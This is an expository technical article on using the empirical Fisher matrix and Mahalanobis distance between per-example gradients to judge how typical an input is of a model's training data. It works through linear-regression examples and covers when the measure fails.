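# Fisher information and Mahalanobis distance in gradient space as a measure of how typical an input is of a model's training data

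## Gradients, Fisher information and Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance in gradient space measures how typical an input is of a model's training data. Each training example has a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to fit that example better. These gradients form a cloud, and the empirical Fisher information matrix describes its shape. A new input whose gradient lies well inside the cloud acts on the parameters much as the training data did, while one whose gradient lies far outside is in this sense unfamiliar. The distance can help someone decide what data to collect next or when to distrust a prediction, because a model produces an output for almost any input, even an unfamiliar one.

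Ronald Fisher defined Fisher information in the 1920s, and Mahalanobis distance dates from 1936, so both are older than neural networks.

### Models, likelihoods and gradients

A parametric model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. The straight line f(x) = a + bx has two, while a large neural network can have billions. The vector θ contains all the parameters, and f_θ(x) is the model's output on the input x. A further rule turns this output into a probability p(y | f_θ(x)) for every possible outcome y, or a probability density if the outcomes are continuous. In regression, the rule is commonly that y follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centered on f_θ(x), with some noise variance σ². In classification, the outputs are scores, one per class, and a standard formula converts them into probabilities that sum to one.

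The log-likelihood of an example is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed outcome. A classifier that gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 has a log-likelihood of about −0.22 on that example, and one that gives it 0.1 has about −2.30. Training searches for the θ with the highest total log-likelihood over the training set. Practitioners usually describe this as minimising a loss, and the two most familiar losses are negative log-likelihoods. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, treat least-squares regression as a model with Gaussian noise of fixed variance, and classification with the cross-entropy loss as a model that outputs class probabilities. A generative model, which learns the distribution of the inputs themselves, has no label to predict, so its log-likelihood is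 log p_θ(x).

A per-example gradient is the derivative of some quantity, computed on a single example, with respect to all of the model's parameters. It is a vector with one entry per parameter, and its meaning depends on which quantity is differentiated.

The *loss gradient* is the gradient of the example's log-likelihood, ∇_θ log p(y | f_θ(x)), which statisticians call the score. The loss has the opposite sign, but this makes no difference to the matrices below because they all multiply gradients in pairs. The gradient points in the direction where a small step in the parameters would raise the example's likelihood fastest, so one can read it as the change that training on this example alone would begin to make. For a supervised model, computing it requires the label y.

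The *prediction gradient* is the gradient of the output, ∇_θ f_θ(x), and can be calculated without a label. It measures how sensitive the output is to each parameter. The term also covers the gradient of a quantity calculated from the output, such as the power of a wind turbine under a neural network's weather forecast, which is one of the examples in *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances* (Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt, 2025).

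With Gaussian noise a simple formula connects the two gradients:

∇_θ log p(y | f_θ(x)) = [(y − f_θ(x)) / σ²] · ∇_θ f_θ(x)

The residual y − f_θ(x) is the amount by which the prediction missed. The loss gradient is the prediction gradient multiplied by the residual over the noise variance. For the line a + bx at x = 3, the prediction gradient is (1, 3) whatever the outcome. If the line predicts 8, the outcome is 10 and σ² is 4, the multiplier is 2/4 = 0.5 and the loss gradient is (0.5, 1.5). An outcome of 6 would give (−0.5, −1.5), and an outcome of exactly 8 would give zero. The label changes only the length and sign of the loss gradient, which always lies on a line through the origin set by the input and the model. The direction of the hypothetical training step is therefore known up to its sign even for an input without a label. In a classifier with many classes, each possible label has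 its own loss gradient, and these need not lie on the same line.

### Distance in units of spread

*On the Generalised Distance in Statistics* (Mahalanobis, 1936) introduced a way to measure how far a point is from a population that spreads out more in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis developed it to compare skulls by their measurements, and an invented example about skulls shows the idea.

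Suppose the length and breadth of skulls in a population each have a variance of 5 mm², and their covariance is 4 mm², so long skulls tend to be broad. Skull A is 2 mm longer and 2 mm broader than average, and skull B is 2 mm longer and 2 mm narrower. Both lie √8 ≈ 2.83 mm from the mean in ordinary distance, and each measurement is within one standard deviation (√5 ≈ 2.24 mm) of its average. Skull A is unremarkable because it is only slightly large and has the usual shape, but skull B is unusual because it is narrow for its length.

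The squared Mahalanobis distance of a point v from a cloud with mean μ and covariance matrix C is

d²(v) = (v − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (v − μ)

The covariance matrix holds the variances on its diagonal (here 5 and 5) and the covariances off it (here 4 and 4). Its inverse shrinks distances along directions in which the cloud is wide and expands them where it is narrow. In *Chapter 3*, a set of lecture notes on metrics for neural networks, Grosse (2021) suggests picturing the result as ordinary distance after stretching the space. In the example, the cloud has a variance of 9 along the diagonal on which length and breadth grow together and 1 across it. The squared Mahalanobis distance is therefore 8/9 ≈ 0.89 for skull A and 8/1 = 8 for skull B, nine times as much.

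Only the off-diagonal entries distinguish the two skulls. If the two 4s are replaced by zeros, both skulls get 8/5 = 1.6. This matters for large networks, where the whole matrix is usually too large to store.

Strictly, the Mahalanobis distance is the square root of this expression, but Schmitt and colleagues use the name for the squared form. Taking the root doesn't change which of two inputs is more unusual by this measure.

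### Two Fisher matrices and the Hessian

Measuring distance between gradients requires a matrix that describes how gradients spread. This matrix is built from the outer product ggᵀ of each gradient g with itself, whose entry in row i and column j is g_i times g_j. Averaging these products over many gradients gives a matrix whose diagonal entries show how strongly the examples act on each parameter. The off-diagonal entries show whether examples that push one parameter up tend to push another up or down.

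The *empirical Fisher* F averages the outer products of the loss gradients over the N training examples, with the labels y_n that those examples really have:

F = (1/N) Σ_n ∇_θ log p(y_n | f_θ(x_n)) ∇_θ log p(y_n | f_θ(x_n))ᵀ

The empirical Fisher measures the spread of the training gradients around zero, while a covariance matrix measures their spread around the mean. According to Grosse's notes, the empirical Fisher equals the covariance of the training gradients plus the outer product of their mean with itself.

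The *true Fisher* has the same form, except that the labels come from the model. For each training input one averages over all the outcomes that the model considers possible, weighting each by the probability the model gives it:

F_true = (1/N) Σ_n E_{y ~ p(y | f_θ(x_n))} [ ∇_θ log p(y | f_θ(x_n)) ∇_θ log p(y | f_θ(x_n))ᵀ ]

For a classifier, one can compute this average exactly, but van de Ven (2025) notes in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* that this takes a separate gradient for every class on every example. The formula does not use the data's labels, so the true Fisher depends only on the model and the inputs and does not measure how well the model fits. Grosse (2013), in the explanatory post *Fisher information*, recommends thinking of it as a measure of how much the model's probability distribution changes when the parameters move a little in some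 direction. For a small move δ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how far apart they are, is about ½ δᵀF_true δ.

The *Hessian* H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss:

H = −(1/N) Σ_n ∇²_θ log p(y_n | f_θ(x_n))

Fisher information measures curvature. At a minimum of the loss, the fit worsens quickly as the parameters move in a direction with a large second derivative, so the data determine the parameters tightly in that direction. In a flat direction, very different parameter values fit the training data about equally well.

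For a model with a single parameter, all three matrices are plain numbers. Let f(x) = θx with σ² = 1, and let the training set be two examples, (x, y) = (1, 5) and (2, 5). Least squares gives θ = 3, with residuals 2 and −1. Each loss gradient is minus the residual times x, which gives −2 and 2. These sum to zero because θ is at the best fit, and the average of their squares gives F = 4. The true Fisher replaces each squared residual with its expected value under the model, σ² = 1, which gives (1² + 2²)/2 = 2.5. The Hessian is also 2.5, because the model is linear in its parameter. The empirical Fisher is larger because the data are noisier than σ² = 1 implies. Setting σ² to the average squared residual, 2.5, brings the numbers closer, but they still differ. The empirical Fisher becomes 0.64 and the other two become 1.

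Kunstner and colleagues stress that the empirical Fisher, despite its name, is not a sampling estimate of the true Fisher, because it uses the real training labels, while the true Fisher is defined with labels drawn from the model. Whether the empirical Fisher can replace the true one is disputed and depends on the purpose. Terminology also varies. Authors close to statistics often use "empirical Fisher" for the matrix with real inputs and model-generated labels, which machine-learning authors call the Fisher. Some papers, including that of Kunstner and colleagues, use sums where the formulas above use averages, so their matrices are N times as large.

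### Unfamiliar inputs and kinds of uncertainty

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the training data. For example, a chest X-ray is OOD for a classifier trained on photographs of animals. A single input is seldom enough to determine with certainty which distribution it came from, so an OOD detector gives each input a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which an input is treated as OOD.

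Uncertainty is a related but different notion. Someone who has tossed a coin a million times knows the chance of heads very precisely but still cannot predict the next toss. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the outcome itself and remains however much data is collected. Someone who has tossed the coin only twice also has epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data and shrinks as data accumulate. Schmitt and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as the variance of the model's output when its parameters are drawn from the posterior, the probability distribution over parameter values given the training data.

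If we fit a line a + bx to noisy data with x between 0 and 10, many slightly different lines fit almost equally well, but their predictions at x = 100 differ widely. Epistemic uncertainty is therefore high at x = 100, although the assumed noise variance is the same as everywhere else. This input is also plainly unlike the training inputs. But an input can be OOD without this disagreement. If images are converted to greyscale before they reach a network, changing their colours without changing the grey values affects neither the network's output nor its gradients.

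Estimates of epistemic uncertainty are harder to evaluate than OOD detectors. Schmitt and colleagues point out that many practical applications have no true value of the epistemic variance to compare with, and that the usual substitute, prediction error, mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. In OOD detection, the experimenter knows where each input came from and can check the scores against that.

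The usual metric for that check is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs that a detector catches against the share of ordinary inputs that it wrongly flags, for every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counting half. If two OOD inputs score 5 and 9 and three ordinary ones score 1, 4 and 6, the OOD input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6 ≈ 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score ordinary inputs higher than OOD ones.

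### The training gradients as a reference cloud

One way to judge whether a query, meaning a new input, is typical of the training data is to compare its gradient with those of the training examples. Schmitt and colleagues describe this in terms of learning steps. A model can't be trained on a query without its label, but the query's prediction gradient still gives the direction that such a step would take, and one can ask whether that direction would be ordinary among the steps that trained the model. The obvious measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance gᵀF⁻¹g, where g is the query's gradient and the empirical Fisher matrix F replaces the covariance matrix. However, the training gradients are loss gradients, while the query's is a prediction gradient, which lacks the factor for the residual and the noise.

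## Deriving the distance, with a worked example

At the end of training, the loss gradients of the training examples average to zero. The empirical Fisher F is then their covariance matrix, and gᵀF⁻¹g is the squared Mahalanobis distance of a query's gradient g from the training gradients.

### From the training gradients to the formula

Let g_n be the loss gradient of training example n at the trained parameters. The N gradients have a mean μ and a covariance matrix C:

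μ = (1/N) Σ_n g_n

C = (1/N) Σ_n (g_n − μ)(g_n − μ)ᵀ

If the training objective has no extra term, such as a penalty on large parameters, the gradient of the total log-likelihood is zero at the optimum. This gradient is the sum of the g_n, so μ = 0. The individual gradients are usually not zero, because other parameters would fit any single example better. But a step that improves the fit to one example worsens it for others, and at the optimum these effects cancel.

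With μ = 0, the matrix C is (1/N) Σ_n g_n g_nᵀ, which is the definition of F. Substituting both into the Mahalanobis formula gives

d²(g) = (g − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (g − μ) = gᵀF⁻¹g

Schmitt and colleagues state this result as a proposition and prove it in an appendix using the same two steps. They assume only that the gradients exist and that training has converged to a local optimum, though F must also be invertible. These weak assumptions are enough because the proposition just shows that a formula equals a distance. It doesn't address whether a large distance goes with a bad prediction.

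### Four points and a line

Take the model f(t) = a + bt with noise variance 1, and the four training examples (−2, −1), (−2, −3), (2, 3) and (2, 1), written as (t, y). The outcomes average −2 at t = −2 and 2 at t = 2. The least-squares line passes through both averages, so the fit is y = t, with a = 0 and b = 1. The prediction gradient at t is (1, t), and because the noise variance is 1, the loss gradient is the residual times (1, t).

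| Example (t, y) | Residual | Loss gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (−2, −1) | 1 | (1, −2) |
| (−2, −3) | −1 | (−1, 2) |
| (2, 3) | 1 | (1, 2) |
| (2, 1) | −1 | (−1, −2) |

The four loss gradients sum to (0, 0), as they should at an optimum. The squares of their first entries average 1 and the squares of their second entries average 4. The products of the two entries are −2, −2, 2 and 2, which cancel. Hence F is the diagonal matrix diag(1, 4), and its inverse is diag(1, 1/4). A query with prediction gradient (1, t) has the distance

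gᵀF⁻¹g = 1 + t²/4

This is 1 at t = 0, 2 at t = 2 and 26 at t = 10. The term t²/4 is the squared Mahalanobis distance of t itself from the training inputs, which have mean 0 and variance 4, and the 1 comes from the intercept. So for a straight line, the distance in gradient space carries the same information as a distance between inputs. In a neural network, the gradient depends on the input in a more complicated way, and the two distances can rank inputs differently.

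The plain squared length of the prediction gradient, 1 + t², is 5 at t = 2 and 101 at t = 10, so it ranks these queries in the same order as the gradient distance does, without needing a matrix. But it depends on the units. If t is a length in centimetres and the data are converted to metres, the two queries become 0.02 and 0.1, and the squared gradient lengths become 1.0004 and 1.01, which are almost equal. The gradient distances are still 2 and 26, because the variance of the training inputs shrinks by the same factor as t².

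Networks have the same problem. Dauncey's blog post *Per-Sample Gradients Show What Your Generative Model Knows* gives the example of dividing a parameter's stored value by 10 and multiplying it by 10 again inside the model. The model's distribution does not change, but this entry of the gradient becomes ten times as large. Dauncey corrects for this by weighting the gradient by the inverse of the true Fisher, and the inverse of the empirical Fisher has the same effect. If new parameters φ replace the old ones through θ = Aφ, with A any invertible matrix, each gradient g becomes Aᵀg and F becomes AᵀFA. The distance is then gᵀA(AᵀFA)⁻¹Aᵀg, and the A's cancel to leave gᵀF⁻¹g.

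### Quantities other than the model's output

Schmitt and colleagues allow the model's output to be replaced by any differentiable quantity u_θ(z) that depends on the same parameters. In one of their examples, f_θ(x) predicts a patient's chance of surviving one year, and u = f¹⁰ is the chance of surviving ten. Training on u directly would require waiting nine more years for the data. The query z can also have a different form from the training inputs, such as a set of patients instead of a single one. An ordinary distance between inputs could not compare the two, but their gradients can be compared because both have one entry per parameter. The matrix F comes from the training of f alone, so the same matrix works for every choice of u.

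Their comparison of learning steps also applies to u. If a step on u_θ(z) would be interchangeable with the steps for the training examples, the model has arguably already learned u_θ(z) well. They conclude that the distance is large if and only if z is out-of-distribution.

This claim is too strong unless the quantity is held fixed. The Mahalanobis distance depends on the gradient's length as well as its direction, so multiplying u by 10 multiplies the distance by 100, although the input is no less familiar. In the survival example, the gradient of u is 10f⁹ times that of f, so the ten-year distance is 100f¹⁸ times the one-year distance. This factor is about 15 for a patient with f = 0.9 and about 0.0004 for one with f = 0.5. The second patient's ten-year chance is close to zero whatever the exact parameters, so a small distance makes sense as a measure of uncertainty, but it doesn't mean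 that the patient resembles the training data.

For another example, let u be the fitted line's predicted change between t = 10 and t = 12, which is f(12) − f(10) = 2b. Its gradient is (0, 2) and its distance is 4/4 = 1, although the two individual predictions have distances of 26 and 37. A straight line has the same slope everywhere, so data between −2 and 2 determine the change from 10 to 12 as tightly as the change from 0 to 2. The distance is calculated assuming that the model's form is correct, so if the true relationship bends somewhere beyond t = 2, the predicted change is wrong but the distance is still 1.

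### How large a typical distance is

A distance of 26 is hard to interpret without knowing how far away the training examples are. If g_n is again the loss gradient of example n, their average distance is the mean of g_nᵀF⁻¹g_n over the training set. This equals the rank of F, which is the number of independent directions the training gradients span.

The proof uses the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The number g_nᵀF⁻¹g_n equals the trace of the matrix F⁻¹g_n g_nᵀ, because tr(AB) = tr(BA). Averaging over the examples gives

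(1/N) Σ_n g_nᵀF⁻¹g_n = tr( F⁻¹ · (1/N) Σ_n g_n g_nᵀ ) = tr(F⁻¹F) = p

where p is the number of parameters, and an invertible F has rank p. If F has no inverse, one can use the pseudo-inverse F⁺, which inverts F in the directions where the training gradients extend and ignores the others. The product F⁺F is then a projection onto those directions, and its trace is the rank of F.

In the example, F has rank 2, and all four training gradients have a distance of exactly 2. For instance, the distance of the gradient (1, −2) is 1 + 4/4 = 2. A query at t = 10 is therefore 13 times as far away as the average training example. In a model with a million parameters and an invertible F, the average distance of the training examples is a million, so a distance of 1,000 would be very small.

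The rank is a slightly low benchmark for new inputs, because each training example contributes to the matrix used to compute its own distance. If we leave the example (2, 3) out of F but keep the fitted line, the distance of its loss gradient rises from 2 to 3. The gap is large here because there are only four examples for two parameters. When there are few training examples relative to parameters, it is fairer to compare a new input's distance with the distances of held-out examples.

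### Leverage in regression

Statisticians had a version of this distance long before neural networks. In linear regression, let X be the matrix whose rows are the inputs, here (1, t_n). The leverage of example n is

h_n = x_nᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x_n

where x_n is row n written as a column. Leverage measures how strongly the observed outcome y_n affects the model's own prediction at that point. It depends only on the inputs, and an example far from the others has a high leverage because few other points hold the line in place there.

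In the example, XᵀX is diag(4, 16), so each training point has a leverage of 1/4 + 4/16 = 0.5. The same formula gives 1/4 + t²/16 for a query at t, which is the gradient distance divided by N = 4. Harris, Eshragh and colleagues (2024) explain in *Efficient Data-Driven Leverage Score Sampling Algorithm for the Minimum Volume Covering Ellipsoid* that the leverage of every training example lies between 0 and 1, and that the leverages sum to the rank of X. This sum is the regression form of the rank identity.

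According to *Randomized algorithms for matrices and data* (2011), regression analysts commonly flag points whose leverage is more than two or three times the average. Applied to the gradient distance in the example, this rule of thumb would set the threshold at 4 or 6 and flag queries beyond |t| ≈ 3.5 or 4.5, respectively. The rule is a convention for choosing which points to inspect and has no fixed error rate.

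If G is the matrix whose rows are the training loss gradients, then F = GᵀG/N, and the distance of training example n is N times the leverage of its row in G. Leverage is between 0 and 1, so no training example can have a distance greater than N. When the parameters outnumber the examples, as they do in many large networks, the distances usually don't distinguish between training examples. If the gradients sum to zero and are otherwise linearly independent, every training example has a distance of exactly N − 1, however atypical it is.

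Leverage also has an equivalent form that *Computation and Applications of Euclidean and Normed Representations of Massive Data* (2026) lists among its well-known properties. Translated to gradients, it reads

gᵀF⁻¹g = max over v of (gᵀv)² / [ (1/N) Σ_n (g_nᵀv)² ]

Here v is a direction in which the parameters could move, and gᵀv is the rate at which the query's quantity changes along it. For the query at t = 10, the ratio is largest at v = (1, 2.5). The numerator is 26² = 676, the denominator is (16 + 16 + 36 + 36)/4 = 26, and the ratio is 26. A large distance means that some change to the parameters would affect the query far more than it would affect the training examples.

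Leverage and gradient distance agree here because all the residuals have the same size. The empirical Fisher weights each example by its squared residual, and leverage does not. Suppose the two outcomes at t = −2 were −1.9 and −2.1 instead of −1 and −3, and the assumed noise variance stayed at 1. The fitted line would still be y = t and the leverages would still be 0.5. But the gradient distance would be 2 for a query at t = 2 and 200 for a query at t = −2, even though half of the training inputs are at t = −2. The line fits the training points there closely, so their loss gradients are small. The query's prediction gradient is ten times as long because it isn't multiplied by a residual. The true Fisher uses the assumed variance in place of the squared residuals, so it would still be diag(1, 4) and give a distance of 2 at both places.

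### Queries without a label

If we used the loss gradient for the query too, the query's gradient would be the same kind of vector as the training gradients. In the four-point example, its distance would be r²(1 + t²/4), where r is the query's residual.

| Query (t, y) | Distance of the loss gradient | Distance of the prediction gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 7) | 50 | 2 |
| (10, 10) | 0 | 26 |
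| (10, 11) | 26 | 26 |

The query (10, 10) is five times as far out as any training input, but its label lies on the line. Its loss gradient and distance are therefore both zero, which makes it look more typical than the training examples. The query (2, 7) has a familiar input but a surprising label, and it gets the largest distance in the table. The loss gradient depends on both how unfamiliar the input is and how wrong the prediction is. The label is also unknown when someone has to decide whether to trust a prediction.

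The prediction gradient separates the two. In regression with constant noise variance, it also ranks queries exactly as averaging over labels drawn from the model does. If the label is drawn from the model's own Gaussian distribution, the squared residual averages σ², so the average distance of the loss gradient is gᵀF⁻¹g/σ², where g is the prediction gradient. The division by σ² matters only when comparing a query with the rank of F, since the rank is an average over loss gradients. The model's single most likely label can't be used to rank queries because it is the prediction itself, which makes the residual and the loss gradient zero for every query.

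In classification, these choices give different results. Consider a two-class classifier that converts a score wᵀx into a probability p for class 1. For a label y of 0 or 1, the loss gradient is (y − p)x, so every way of filling in the label gives xᵀF⁻¹x times a multiplier that depends on p.

| Gradient used for the query | Multiplier | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 1 | 1 |
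| Loss gradient, distance averaged over the model's labels | p(1 − p) | 0.25 | 0.0099 |
| Loss gradient for the predicted label | (1 − p)² | 0.25 | 0.0001 |
| Predicted probability | p²(1 − p)² | 0.0625 | 0.0001 |
| Loss gradient for a label split equally between the classes | (0.5 − p)² | 0 | 0.24 |

Only the gradient of the score leaves out the classifier's confidence. With the next three choices, a confident prediction shrinks the distance by a factor of a hundred or more, so an unfamiliar input that the classifier confidently misclassifies can look typical. In *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) use the gradient of the predicted probability or, for generated text, of the mean probability of its tokens. They want to estimate the variance of that probability, so a small value for a confident prediction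 is not necessarily a fault.

A predicted label can also be wrong, especially on unfamiliar data. *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (2024) uses gradients to estimate a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled data. Because of this risk, it uses the predicted label only when the classifier's confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise picks a label at random. This assumes that the classifier makes most of its mistakes when its confidence is low.

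Other methods fix an artificial label in advance. Lee, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2022), in *Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use "confounding labels", which differ from the labels seen in training, and interpret the gradient as the amount of change the model would need to represent the input. A common choice gives every class the same probability. *Pixel-wise Gradient Uncertainty for Convolutional Neural Networks applied to Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2023) predicts that this label will produce a large gradient on OOD inputs. GradNorm, a detector from *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021), uses the same label but treats a large gradient as a sign of an ordinary input. Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, point out a similar conflict between GradNorm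 and earlier work. The last row of the table supports GradNorm's reasoning in the two-class case, provided the classifier is confident on familiar inputs and unsure on unfamiliar ones. These detectors mostly use the plain length of the gradient, without F⁻¹, but they also require choosing a label.

Averaging over the model's own labels requires care about the order of operations. The average of the loss gradients themselves is always zero:

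Σ_y p(y) ∇_θ log p(y) = Σ_y ∇_θ p(y) = ∇_θ 1 = 0

One must therefore compute the distance for each label before averaging. Igoe and colleagues tried both orders with squared lengths, on six pairings of three image datasets. Averaging the squared lengths gave a mean AUROC of 0.921, while averaging the gradients first gave 0.725. The averaged gradient is zero in exact arithmetic, so the second result presumably reflects rounding errors or some detail of the implementation.

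The correct average equals tr(F⁻¹F_x), where F_x is the true Fisher of the single input x. *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information* (2019) computes the trace of F_x alone, which amounts to replacing F⁻¹ with the identity matrix. This trace detects adversarial examples (inputs deliberately altered to mislead a classifier) with an AUROC of 0.94 on images of handwritten digits. The paper also describes a way to reduce the number of classes so that the amount of computation no longer grows with that number.

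The problem does not arise for generative models, because a query's loss gradient needs no label and is the same kind of vector as the training gradients.

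## What must hold at the end of training

The formula gᵀF⁻¹g equals a squared Mahalanobis distance from the training gradients only if those gradients average to zero and F has an inverse. Large networks often fail both conditions. The distance also measures typicality only if the residuals are about as large as the model assumes and the distribution of gradients is roughly elliptical.

### When the mean gradient is not zero

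The mean gradient μ is usually not exactly zero at the end of training. Many practitioners stop early to avoid fitting noise, and most optimise on small random batches, which keeps the parameters moving around an optimum instead of settling on it. Weight decay also keeps μ from reaching zero, even when training converges completely. It adds a penalty of (α/2)‖θ‖² to the average loss, and at the optimum the pull of the data balances the pull of the penalty, so μ = αθ.

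The empirical Fisher is then the covariance C of the training gradients plus the term μμᵀ. This term has rank one, meaning that it adds spread along a single direction. The standard formula for inverting such a sum gives

gᵀF⁻¹g = gᵀC⁻¹g − (gᵀC⁻¹μ)² / (1 + m²), where m² = μᵀC⁻¹μ

The extra term can only reduce a query's measured distance. It has the most effect when the query's gradient is parallel to μ, where it divides the distance by 1 + m².

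In the four-point example, a weight decay of α = 4 halves the slope of the fitted line. Gradient descent from a = b = 0 passes through the same line on its way to the optimum, so stopping early can have the same result. At a slope of 0.5, the residuals are 0, −2, 2 and 0, and the loss gradients are (0, 0), (−2, 4), (2, 4) and (0, 0). Their mean is (0, 2), so F is diag(2, 8) while C is diag(2, 4). For a query at t = 10, gᵀF⁻¹g is 13 and gᵀC⁻¹g is 25.5. This case is severe, with m² = 1, whereas a weight decay of 0.04 gives m² ≈ 0.0004 and changes no distance by more than 0.04 percent.

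Centring the gradients, by subtracting μ from each one before building the matrix, fixes this and turns F into C. One can also subtract μ from a query's loss gradient, but a prediction gradient has no definite sign, because the missing residual could be positive or negative. Averaging the centred distance over g and −g gives gᵀC⁻¹g + m². Since m² is the same for every query, gᵀC⁻¹g alone ranks queries in the same order.

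Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, consider both a centred and an uncentred distance for generative models. They expect the two to perform similarly because the mean gradient is zero at the maximum-likelihood parameters. They mainly use the uncentred distance, which avoids a pass through the training set. This shortcut relies on the model having converged, and the size of m² shows how far a particular model is from convergence.

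The true Fisher does not have this problem, because loss gradients always average to zero over labels drawn from the model. It is therefore a covariance matrix even halfway through training. For the line with slope 0.5 it is still diag(1, 4), and the query at t = 10 still has a distance of 26.

The Hessian is more fragile than either Fisher matrix. Schmitt and colleagues note that one can invert it safely only at a local minimum, which noisy optimisation may not reach exactly. Elsewhere it can have negative eigenvalues, so the "distance" of some queries can be negative. Neither Fisher matrix can have negative eigenvalues, because both are averages of outer products.

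### Residuals smaller than the model assumes

In the four-point example, fitting the two points at t = −2 ten times more closely raised the distance there from 2 to 200, but the distance under the true Fisher did not change. If the residuals at all four points shrink from 1 to 0.1 while the assumed noise variance stays at 1, F falls from diag(1, 4) to diag(0.01, 0.04). The distance of every query then becomes 100 times as large, but the training examples' own loss gradients stay at a distance of 2.

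A factor common to all queries doesn't affect their ranking. Dividing gᵀF⁻¹g by a σ² re-estimated from the residuals can also remove the factor, which brings the query at t = 2 back to 2. But a network fits some training examples much more closely than others, and no single noise variance can correct for that.

The dependence on residuals is central to the critique by Kunstner and colleagues, who object to using the empirical Fisher as a substitute for the Hessian. For least squares with σ² = 1, the Hessian of the average loss is

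H = (1/N) Σ_n ∇f_n ∇f_nᵀ + (1/N) Σ_n (f_n − y_n) ∇²f_n

where f_n is the model's output on training example n. The first sum is the true Fisher. The second vanishes as the residuals do, so the true Fisher approaches the Hessian as the fit improves. The empirical Fisher is (1/N) Σ_n (y_n − f_n)² ∇f_n ∇f_nᵀ, which goes to zero in the same limit.

One defence of the empirical Fisher is that it fits the definition of a generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, a standard approximation to the Hessian. Such a matrix is built by splitting the loss into an inner and an outer function and keeping only the curvature of the outer one. Kunstner and colleagues accept that the empirical Fisher fits this definition, but argue that it relies on a bad split. The outer function is the logarithm and the inner function is the model's probability, which contains an exponential when the noise is Gaussian. The logarithm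 and the exponential cancel in the loss, but this split keeps only the logarithm's curvature.

A more common defence is that the three matrices agree at a minimum. Kunstner and colleagues show that this requires some setting of the model's parameters to reproduce the true distribution of the labels, and enough data to find that setting. The training labels are then distributed like labels drawn from the model, so both averages of outer products and the Hessian converge to the same matrix. In the four-point example, all three are diag(1, 4) because the squared residuals equal the assumed variance.

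High accuracy does not guarantee a correct model. In Kunstner and colleagues' illustrative logistic regressions, the incorrect models classify at least 85 percent of the examples correctly and the correct one only 73 percent, but the empirical Fisher is a good approximation only for the correct one. A deep network may be flexible enough to represent the true distribution, but it usually has too little data for its capacity. It can fit the training labels almost perfectly, which brings F close to zero but generally not the Hessian. Far from a minimum, the two Fisher matrices can disagree so much that, on one regression dataset, optimisation steps computed with them pointed in almost opposite directions.

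A two-class classifier shows the effect of memorising labels. Each training example has weight (y − p)² in F and p(1 − p) in the true Fisher, where y is the label (0 or 1) and p is the predicted probability of class 1. Suppose p = 0.99 for each of 100 examples. If 99 of them are labelled class 1, both weights average 0.0099. If all 100 are labelled class 1 and p stays the same, the average weight in F is 99 times smaller, at 0.0001, while the true Fisher does not change.

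Part of this critique does not apply to the gradient distance, which uses F to describe the spread of the gradients and not the curvature of the loss. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that "empirical Fisher" may be a misnomer and that the matrix is better described as the second moment of the gradients. Schmitt and colleagues therefore don't need a correct model for their out-of-distribution interpretation, although they do need one to interpret the same formula as the variance of a Bayesian posterior. The problem of scale still applies, because when all the residuals are tiny, F is still the correct covariance matrix of the training gradients, but a large distance reflects a close fit to the training data as much as an unfamiliar input.

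Replacing F with the true Fisher solves this for regression with a fixed noise variance, but only partly for classification. Soen and Sun prove in *Trade-Offs of Diagonal Fisher Information Matrix Estimators* that the largest eigenvalue of the true Fisher information about a classifier's scores is at most 1 minus the sum of the squared class probabilities. This bound goes to zero as the classifier becomes certain. In the two-class example, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the weight p(1 − p) from 0.0099 to about 0.001. A very confident classifier can therefore have a small true Fisher, and large distances, even if it has not memorised any labels.

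The substitution need not take much computation. In regression, the true Fisher follows directly from the gradients of the predictions on the training inputs. For a classifier, Kunstner and colleagues point out that drawing one label per input from the model gives an unbiased estimate with the same amount of computation as F. This estimate is noisy, and Soen and Sun found the most noise in the last layer of a network trained on handwritten digits. An equivalent formula based on second derivatives has no label noise in that layer.

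The true Fisher ignores the real labels, so it leaves out any information in them, for example that outcomes are much noisier in one region than the model assumes.

### More parameters than examples

F is an average of N outer products, each of rank one, so its rank is at most N. If the network has more parameters than training examples, F therefore has no inverse. The distance can still be defined with the pseudo-inverse F⁺, but it is then usually N − 1 for every training example.

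To see why, let G again be the matrix whose rows are the training loss gradients. The distance of training example n is

g_nᵀF⁺g_n = N · [G(GᵀG)⁺Gᵀ]_nn

The matrix in brackets projects vectors with N entries onto the column space of G. At an optimum without weight decay, the training gradients sum to zero, so the entries of each column of G do too. If the gradients are otherwise linearly independent, the columns span every vector whose entries sum to zero. Projecting onto that space subtracts the average from each entry, so the matrix is I − (1/N)11ᵀ, where 1 is a vector of ones. Its diagonal entries are all 1 − 1/N, and multiplying by N gives N − 1.

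For example, the gradients (1, 0, 0), (0, 100, 0) and (−1, −100, 0) sum to zero, and all three have a distance of 2, although the second is a hundred times as long as the first. If the gradients are linearly independent, their sum isn't zero, the projection is the identity, and every distance is N. So the undamped distance can't identify unusual training examples, whether or not training has converged.

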